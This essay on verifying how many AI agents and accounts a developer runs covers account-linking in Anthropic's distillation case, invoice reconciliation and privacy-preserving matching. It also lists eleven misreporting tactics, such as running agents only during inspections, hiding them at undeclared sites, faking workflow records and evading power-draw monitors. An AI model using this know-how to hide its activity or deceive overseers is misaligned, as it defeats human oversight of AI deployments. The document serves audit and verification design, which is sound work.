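If Anthropic is right, three companies were behind 24,000 accounts, an average of 8,000 each. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which wouldn't be unusual for a regular Claude user. Anthropic says a typical prompt could look harmless on its own, and that the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A provider that reviews accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

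But the companies may not have run the accounts themselves. Anthropic says they used commercial services that resell access to Claude. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts are among the 24,000. An auditor could count such a network as one reseller or count all the customers behind it, which would require the reseller's records. The services also used accounts on other companies' cloud platforms, so no single provider could see the whole network.

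Each type of link can mislead on its own. Colleagues share an office internet connection, and a reseller may use one payment card for dozens of unrelated customers. Errors can also spread when a program merges every linked pair of accounts. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an internet address with C, the program will treat all three as one customer, even if A and C are unrelated. Several independent links between the same accounts are much stronger evidence, and Anthropic describes several such links for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

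Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the conclusion, but outsiders can't check it because the company's post doesn't include the list of accounts or the underlying data. Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it uses the case to argue for export controls that it already supported. Fortune (2026) and TechInformed reported the same figures, but took them from Anthropic. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article.

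### Checking a developer's accounts against its bills

An auditor can check a developer's list of accounts against other companies' records. For example, a start-up that builds its agents on another company's model might declare that it used 120 accounts and spent $2.4 million in September.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Start-up's declaration | 120 accounts in use, $2.4 million |
| Provider's invoices | 128 accounts, $2.7 million |
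| Start-up's bank payments | $2.7 million to the provider and $500,000 to a reseller |
| Provider's usage logs | Activity on 113 of the 128 accounts |

The auditor checks each account on the start-up's list against the provider's records to find accounts that don't exist or were never used. All 120 exist, but 15 had no activity in September. The auditor also asks the provider for every account linked to the start-up's companies, billing accounts and payment cards to find accounts that the start-up left out. This turns up eight more, which cost $300,000. Three belonged to a company that the start-up bought in mid-September, and the start-up closed another on 2 September. The start-up still has to explain the other four.

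The start-up therefore had 113 accounts in use, so it overstated the total by seven even though it left eight out. An auditor has to compare individual accounts, because one who compared only the totals would have seen a difference of 6% and might have let it pass.

The bank payments suggest that the developer also has accounts through the reseller, which the provider's records couldn't show. The $500,000 the reseller received would pay for about 24 more accounts at the average cost of the others, but it might have paid for one very busy account or a hundred small ones.

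Bills can also help estimate how many agents a developer could have run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second costs $1.80 an hour. The provider's bill of $2.7 million would cover 1.5 million agent-hours, or about 2,100 active agents on average over the month. If the start-up advertised 20,000 agents working round the clock, it would need to explain who paid for the rest. A large discount, a cheaper model or much slower agents could account for some of the difference.

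Small mismatches are normal because providers give free credits to new companies, sell capacity in advance, and may bill September's use in October. The auditor should ask about these practices before treating a mismatch as a false declaration.

The provider's records are better evidence than the start-up's own because the start-up can't change them. The provider wrote the invoices to get paid, probably before anyone planned an audit. It would lose money if it recorded too little use, and the start-up would complain if it recorded too much. The people who prepared the start-up's declaration may also control its logs. The auditor should therefore get invoices and usage logs directly from the provider, since a copy that passes through the start-up could have pages missing.

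Independent records have gaps too. A provider may not want to upset a large customer, and it has no record of agents the start-up runs on its own machines.

### Resellers and shared accounts

Resellers make it very hard to count customers. Mayer Brown reports that they generally don't track who their customers are. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule also covers computing that restricted companies get through an intermediary.

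If the reseller in the 600-account example had kept no customer records, the auditor could have confirmed only 118 owners. The reseller's 80 accounts could have added anywhere from none to 80 new customers, so the total would have been between 118 and 198, assuming no account served more than one customer. The auditor should report that range instead of counting the reseller as one customer.

Many people can share one account. An app with 10,000 users may reach a model through a single access key, so the provider's bills will show one customer. Some providers let the app's maker attach a code for each user to every request, and an auditor could count those codes. But the app's maker creates the codes, so it could invent some for users who don't exist.

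A provider can look for signs that an account is shared, such as sign-ins from Lagos and Toronto within ten minutes of each other. This is weak evidence, since one person may be using a service that disguises their location, or a company may run its software in several countries.

### Privacy and small customers

Names, phone numbers and internet addresses are personal data under European privacy law, so a provider needs a legal basis for sharing them with an auditor and should share only what the auditor needs. The provider can replace names with codes that show only which accounts have the same owner, as in a registry that uses pseudonyms.

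Codes can also work across providers. Two providers could each combine each customer's company registration number with a shared secret key, hash the result, and send the hashes to the auditor. The auditor counts the matches without learning any company's name. The secret key stops outsiders from guessing the entries, as the random number does in a committed list. Both providers must record the same number for a company. If one has the parent company's number and the other has a subsidiary's, the hashes won't match.

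Identity checks take time and money, and small companies have less of both than multinationals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, wanted the Department of Commerce to assess what its proposal would cost small companies, and argued that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identifying customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Both were commenting on a measure against hackers, and even if they are right about that, shutting down abusive accounts doesn't reveal who owns the others, so counting customers would still require some form of identification.

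Egan and Heim's threshold would spare most small customers, but it is hard to apply. A customer's accounts could each be far below the threshold but far above it in total, and the provider can't add them together until it knows they have the same owner. A provider could sensibly compromise by asking everyone for a verified payment method, and investigating ownership only when an account is large or shares several details with others. This would miss some customers with many small accounts, but checking the owners of every account would cost far more and drive away many people who only want to try a model.

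### What if the provider is also the developer?

When a company runs agents on its own computers, no outside provider bills it for the computing. Google, for example, runs its AI models in its own data centres. It may charge one department for computing that another provides, but only its own books record those charges. An auditor can still get records from the company's electricity suppliers and chip manufacturers. These show how much computing the company could do, but not how many accounts or agents used it.

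A developer that rents its computing leaves better records, because the cloud company's invoices show how much computing it bought in total. The auditor can subtract what went to other uses. For example, 10,000 rented chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in September. If serving customers takes 5 million and training takes 1.5 million, 700,000 are left for agents inside the company. That equals about 970 chips running all month, enough for roughly 36,000 active agents at the DeepSeek rate.

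An outsider supplies the first figure, but the developer supplies the other two and could make its internal use look smaller by overstating what customers or training used. The auditor can ask a random sample of customers to confirm their bills, but customers can't confirm how much training used.

The cloud company may not be fully independent either. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing, so each would benefit if Anthropic looked successful. Falsifying invoices would be a big risk for that benefit, but an auditor should still compare the invoices with the payments in the bank records of both Anthropic and the cloud company.

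A model provider's own customer total is also hard to verify. Banks and card companies have independent records of paying customers but not of free accounts, so a provider could add a million free accounts to its total without contradicting any outside record.

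## How could a determined misreporter still pass these checks?

A developer could leave free accounts out of its report without any outside record contradicting it. This is one gap among many, and a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor would look for the largest. The auditor should assume that the developer controls its own software, may be able to rewrite its own logs, knows the rules of the audit and has money to spend. Without accomplices, the developer normally can't change another company's invoices, choose which entries the auditor samples, or stop every employee from talking.

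*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing such an opponent could hide. It assumes that a data centre's operator controls what the chips compute, how fast they run and which number formats they use, while the inspector trusts only its own electricity meter. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the inspector couldn't rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule designed to avoid detection hid at least 41%.

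Further checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced the worst case to 5.9%. On 10,000 chips, that would still equal 590 chips, or about 22,000 active agents at the rate reported for DeepSeek's older models. The calculation also assumes that the declared work happened, which a meter can't confirm, so it doesn't protect against inflation.

Scher and Thiergart plan for governments that have large budgets and might build a secret data centre. A start-up that wants a bigger number for a press release probably can't build one, but it can easily fill a registry with empty entries.

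### Eleven ways to misreport a total

The costs in the table use the same illustrative prices as earlier examples: $50 for a false identity, $1.80 an hour for an active agent and $30,000 for a chip.

| Method | Check it weakens | Cost at scale | Evidence left | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inflation* | | | | |
| Favourable definition | Any check that uses the reporter's own counting rule | Almost nothing | The rule itself, and changes between reports | Totals under a rule the auditor sets |
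| Empty or scripted entries | Registry counts and simple liveness checks | Almost nothing where registration is free | Repeated templates, no completed tasks, no computing bills | New tasks for a random sample |
| Borrowed or bought identities | Identity checks and limits per owner | $45,000 for 9,000 agents, at ten per identity | Shared payment sources; owners who know little about their agents | Direct contact with owners, and payment records |
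| Agents run only during inspections | Liveness checks and one-day hardware readings | $864,000 a day for 20,000 agents | A jump in computing use around the inspection | Unannounced tests, and bills for the whole period |
| *Understatement* | | | | |
| Relabelling agents as ordinary software | Registries and lists based on product names | Little | Repeated model calls and actions by the "ordinary" software | An account of all model use, whatever its label |
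| Many agents under one identifier | Registry counts and matching between lists | Little, though security suffers | One identifier active in several places at once | Session records and computing use per identifier |
| Splitting activity below a threshold | Rules that exempt small operators | Extra companies, contracts and accounts | Common owners, staff, payments or code | Totals by owner, and random checks below the threshold |
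| Moving agents to affiliates or undeclared sites | Site inspections and the developer's own logs | $24 million in chips for 30,000 agents | Chip purchases, electricity, transfers of money and staff | Chip tracking, supplier records and interviews |
| *Collusion* | | | | |
| With a registrar | Identity checks and the registry itself | One bribe may cover any number of entries | Conflicts with other registries or outside witnesses | Independent contact with owners |
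| With a provider | Invoices and usage logs | A bribe, plus false accounts that have to agree | Mismatches with bank, chip or power records | Records from the provider's own suppliers |
| With an auditor | Every check that auditor carries out | One bribe | Missing test results, or failures without follow-up | A second auditor who repeats a random part |

### Making the count too high

The easiest way for a developer to raise its count is to define "agent" broadly, which may not be dishonest. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has an "agentic loop", in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. They limit their report to agents built on language models, but they mention that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops. A company that used the loop test without that limit could count software it had owned for years.

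The loop test would also probably count a sub-agent that only searches and reads web pages, which the stricter criteria of the AI Agent Index would exclude. An auditor can't call the total under either definition false, but can set the definition before the count and make the reporter recalculate its previous total whenever the definition changes. Otherwise, a company could report rapid growth in a year when it added no agents.

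Scripted entries are easier to expose, because a simple script can sign a message but can't complete an unfamiliar task with several steps. The reporter might then invent records of work the agents never did. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested how well re-running an AI workflow exposes a false record. The output varies between runs, so the checker has to accept any result that is close enough. When a dishonest record-keeper submitted a confident but wrong answer to the actual question, the record passed in 26 of 29 trials. Re-running the workflow five times instead of once didn't help, and 27 of 29 passed.

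In the same tests, a record-keeper who refused to hand over a document failed at once. There were only five such trials for each kind of document, and they just confirmed that the rule worked as intended. This matters for counting agents because anyone who asks for a missing log entry will notice the gap, but an invented entry may look like all the others. Exact re-runs of a model, where the software allows them, leave much less room for invention.

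Borrowed identities are difficult to detect from documents because the documents are genuine. A bank considering a loan to a company can find the company's managers through a state registry and contact them. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no phone number to call and no manager to meet. The auditor must therefore contact the agent's human owner, who may have agreed to lie. But someone who has only rented out their name may not know what the agent does, and somebody else has probably paid for its computing.

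The $45,000 in the table would buy 900 identities. If these belong to real people who know about the arrangement, the reporter also has to pay them again whenever the registry asks them to verify themselves, and rely on all 900 to keep the arrangement secret.

Running 20,000 agents around the clock would cost about $26 million in computing over a 30-day month, but a company that claims to do so could run them only on the day of an inspection for $864,000. Unannounced inspections make this harder, and checking the whole month's bills makes it almost pointless. Baker and colleagues warn that dishonest operators might recognise a test from its wording or internet address, although they think this may be difficult. Auditors can make it more difficult by using tests that resemble ordinary requests.

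### Making the count too low

A company can truthfully leave an agent out of its total if it redesigns the agent to always follow the same fixed steps. The software then has no agentic loop, so it's no longer an agent under the definition of Reid and colleagues. If the company only changes the name in its documents and the software still chooses its own steps, the total is false. The auditor can use records of what the software did to distinguish these cases, provided the records are genuine.

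It's safer to start with all the computing the company uses and ask what each part was for, because relabeling an agent doesn't change how much computing it needs. The company's answers also have to be plausible. As an example of an implausible one, Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

The same approach helps when many agents share an identifier. If a typical agent writes 50 tokens a second, an identifier that produces 5,000 a second probably covers about a hundred agents. But sharing an identifier may also be innocent, since a developer may see all the copies as one agent.

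*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring every copy of an AI agent to register at the moment of copying. The paper claims this would prevent Sybil identities "by construction within the registered population". Even if that is right, an owner who wants to understate a total will leave the extra agents unregistered. The registry's infrastructure would refuse to pass on messages from unregistered copies, but this only affects copies that need to send messages through it.

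A developer could also exploit a treaty's thresholds. Suppose the treaty treats fewer than 1,000 undeclared agents as too few to matter. A developer could hide 900 at its known sites and another 900 elsewhere, and each group would be under the threshold although the total was 1,800. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each category, so that the two together can't exceed the original figure. This seems sensible, but each additional category requires lower thresholds, and eventually they may be smaller than the checks can measure.

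Moving agents to an undeclared site costs more, and more people are likely to know about it. Baker and colleagues list those who might know, including construction and maintenance workers, security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. Most of them would be involved only if the site was large. The 30,000 agents in the table need about 810 chips, which a developer could rent from an affiliate without building anything. In that case the affiliate's invoices may be the best evidence, and the auditor needs a legal right to see them.

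### Accomplices

A corrupt registrar is especially useful to a developer that wants to overstate its count, because the registrar can invent owners and agents together and sign every entry correctly. The auditor can still catch this by contacting a random sample of the owners without going through the registrar. A corrupt provider can help a developer overstate or understate its count, but the provider's false invoices also have to match its bank records, tax returns and chip capacity.

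When an auditor finds hidden agents on rented chips, it may be unclear whether the cloud provider was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report their customers' violations. Providers can notice violations more easily than outsiders can, so a failure to report one could indicate that the provider was complicit. It could also mean that the provider was incompetent or that the customer deceived it. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese companies suggest that such deception is possible.

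Corrupting the auditor may be the most powerful method, because it can weaken every check at once. Publishing the random number that selects the sample stops an auditor from picking only genuine entries, but the auditor could still ignore failures. A second auditor, whom the reporter neither chooses nor pays, could repeat a small random part of the work. The first auditor would have to commit to the results before anyone knew the second auditor's sample, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards.

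Every accomplice adds a risk of exposure. For illustration, if each independently has a 2% chance of revealing the scheme in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% with five accomplices and 64% with fifty. A careful misreporter will therefore involve as few people as possible. Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI systems take over more engineering work. They mention that developers might have to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove this training, but those people would then also know about the violation.

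### Why do the checks need separate evidence?

Suppose three checks each have a 40% chance of detecting a false total. If they are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

If all three checks use the same falsified log, a log good enough to pass one will probably pass the others, and the chance of detection stays near 0.4. Replacing one of the three with a check of the provider's invoices raises that chance to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

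Checks can seem independent when they aren't. A company might show an auditor a live display of its agents, a monthly usage report and a list of active identifiers, all drawn from one database. The auditor should ask who can change each record, and whether one change would alter all three.

A check can also depend on evidence that the reporter influenced earlier. For example, a power monitor depends on its recording of permitted work. Kimpson tested faulty monitors on some known training. This revealed the fault in one monitor that missed hidden work but not in another, so passing such a test doesn't prove that a monitor works. A log or an invoice from a separate source might reveal what the monitor missed.

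Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification, which range from security features in chips to national intelligence, as "largely independent". In a small operation, though, whistleblowing and staff interviews can easily fail together because both depend on the same few employees.

The calculation of 0.784 also assumes that all three checks test for the same method of misreporting. If each covers a different method, the reporter can choose the one it is least likely to be caught using. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. If an auditor has a 90% chance of detecting false registry entries and a 10% chance of detecting agents at undeclared sites, it should expect a reporter that has a motive to understate its total to run agents at undeclared sites. Spending more on registry checks wouldn't help the auditor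 detect those agents.

### When does honesty pay?

An auditor doesn't have to catch every misreporter if the penalty is high enough. Suppose a false total brings a gain G. If the auditor detects it, which happens with probability p, the reporter loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. On average, misreporting earns

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is negative, and honesty pays, when

p > G / (G + F)

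With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the probability of detection has to exceed 10 / 50 = 0.2 to deter misreporting. Even three checks that all use the same falsified log would be enough, since they detect the false total with probability 0.4.

The penalty may be much smaller for a start-up close to bankruptcy, because it can't pay a large fine and has little reputation to lose. If F is only 5, the probability has to exceed 10 / 15, or about 0.67. Three independent checks would still deter the start-up, but three checks on one log wouldn't, and neither would the mixed set that reaches 0.64.

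*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to audit companies that train and run private AI models for clients, and argues that checking even a small share of the work can deter tampering. If a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work and the client checks 1% of the blocks, the chance of detection is about 65%. The proposal assumes that a single detection destroys trust permanently, which makes the penalty for being caught very large. That may be realistic for a small supplier that clients can easily replace, but a government that depends on one cloud provider might have to keep using it even after catching it.

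The probability p must also account for the chance that anyone looks and that the authorities act on what they find. Baker and colleagues cite a 2021 report that nobody had ever conducted a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty allows them. If a set of checks would detect a false total with probability 0.4 but the authorities respond only half the time, the effective probability is 0.2. A reporter who gains 10 if unpunished and loses 40 if punished would then do equally well by reporting falsely or honestly.

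### Honest mistakes and false accusations

Some false entries will be accidents. An employee may delete an agent and forget to update the registry, or a company may count the agents of a business it hasn't finished buying. If 2% of an honest list is wrong and the auditor tests 299 entries, the auditor has over a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. A rule that punished a single false entry would therefore punish nearly every reporter with a long list. A better rule would set a margin in advance and penalise only totals clearly outside it.

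An error margin also gives a dishonest reporter room to cheat. With a 5% margin, a platform with 12,000 agents could add 600 to every report without a penalty. The auditor can check whether the errors keep favouring the reporter. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, eight in a row in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But a company that has misunderstood the counting rule will also make the same mistake every month, so a consistent pattern justifies questions but doesn't prove deceit.

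Adding checks also increases the number of false accusations. Suppose 1,000 companies report totals, 50 of them falsely, and an auditor applies three independent checks to each. Each check flags a false total with probability 0.4 and an honest one with probability 0.05. If one flag is enough for an accusation, the auditor will accuse about 39 dishonest companies and 135 honest ones. If the auditor requires two flags, the numbers fall to about 18 and 7. Most accusations would then be correct, but nearly two-thirds of the dishonest companies would escape.

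An auditor can avoid some of this trade-off by treating the first alarm as a reason to look more closely. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence:

- asking for an explanation;
- investigating the site or activity in question more intensively;
- using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
- in extreme cases, demanding that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation.

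Partial penalties are meant to deter anyone from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. But they will sometimes fall on honest reporters, which makes honesty less attractive. If an honest reporter has a 10% chance of mistakenly receiving the full penalty of 40, the detection probability needed to make honesty the better choice rises from 0.2 to (10 + 0.1 × 40) / 50 = 0.28.

Accusations can also be dishonest. Baker and colleagues note that rewarding employees for reporting wrongdoing may also encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when someone independently confirms the claim. Competitors have a motive to lie even without a reward. Xiong and colleagues found that building up or ruining an agent's reputation on ERC-8004 had a median cost of at most 5.5 cents. An auditor who treated a hundred anonymous complaints as independent evidence would be easy to manipulate.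 The accused company should be able to see the evidence, with informants' names removed, and have another auditor repeat the test.

### Can any count survive such easy copying?

Several researchers believe that combining imperfect checks can expose large violations. Harack and colleagues reach their optimistic conclusion about data centres even though they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small sites and will use AI for state secrets. Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers could provide meaningful evidence by itself, once researchers solve the remaining technical problems.

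Others doubt that anyone can reliably count something so easy to copy. Xia and colleagues point out that no current standard guarantees that two AI voters are distinct. They suggest that a future test might use a model's characteristic behaviour, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. But behaviour wouldn't distinguish two copies of one model, a statement relies on the party under suspicion, and a deposit only makes false agents more expensive. Scher and Thiergart, who are otherwise hopeful about verification, say it is difficult to monitor all the copies of a model in use, because an inspector has to know about every one of them.

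The two sides are partly discussing different things. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues want to verify what large amounts of computing were used for, which doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and the next begins. Xia and colleagues do have to decide this, because they want to give agents votes. For votes, the sceptics seem to be right at present, because nothing in the table would stop an owner from dividing one agent's work among ten real agents with the same goal.

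How easily a developer could hide the number of agents it runs at once depends on scale. A developer that declared 100,000 active agents but ran a million would need about 24,000 undeclared chips at the DeepSeek rate. It would have to buy or rent the chips, power them and find people to maintain them, so several independent checks would each have a reasonable chance of exposing it. A developer that declared 300 agents but ran 3,000 would be understating its total by the same proportion, but would need only about 73 undeclared chips, which would fit in ten ordinary AI servers.
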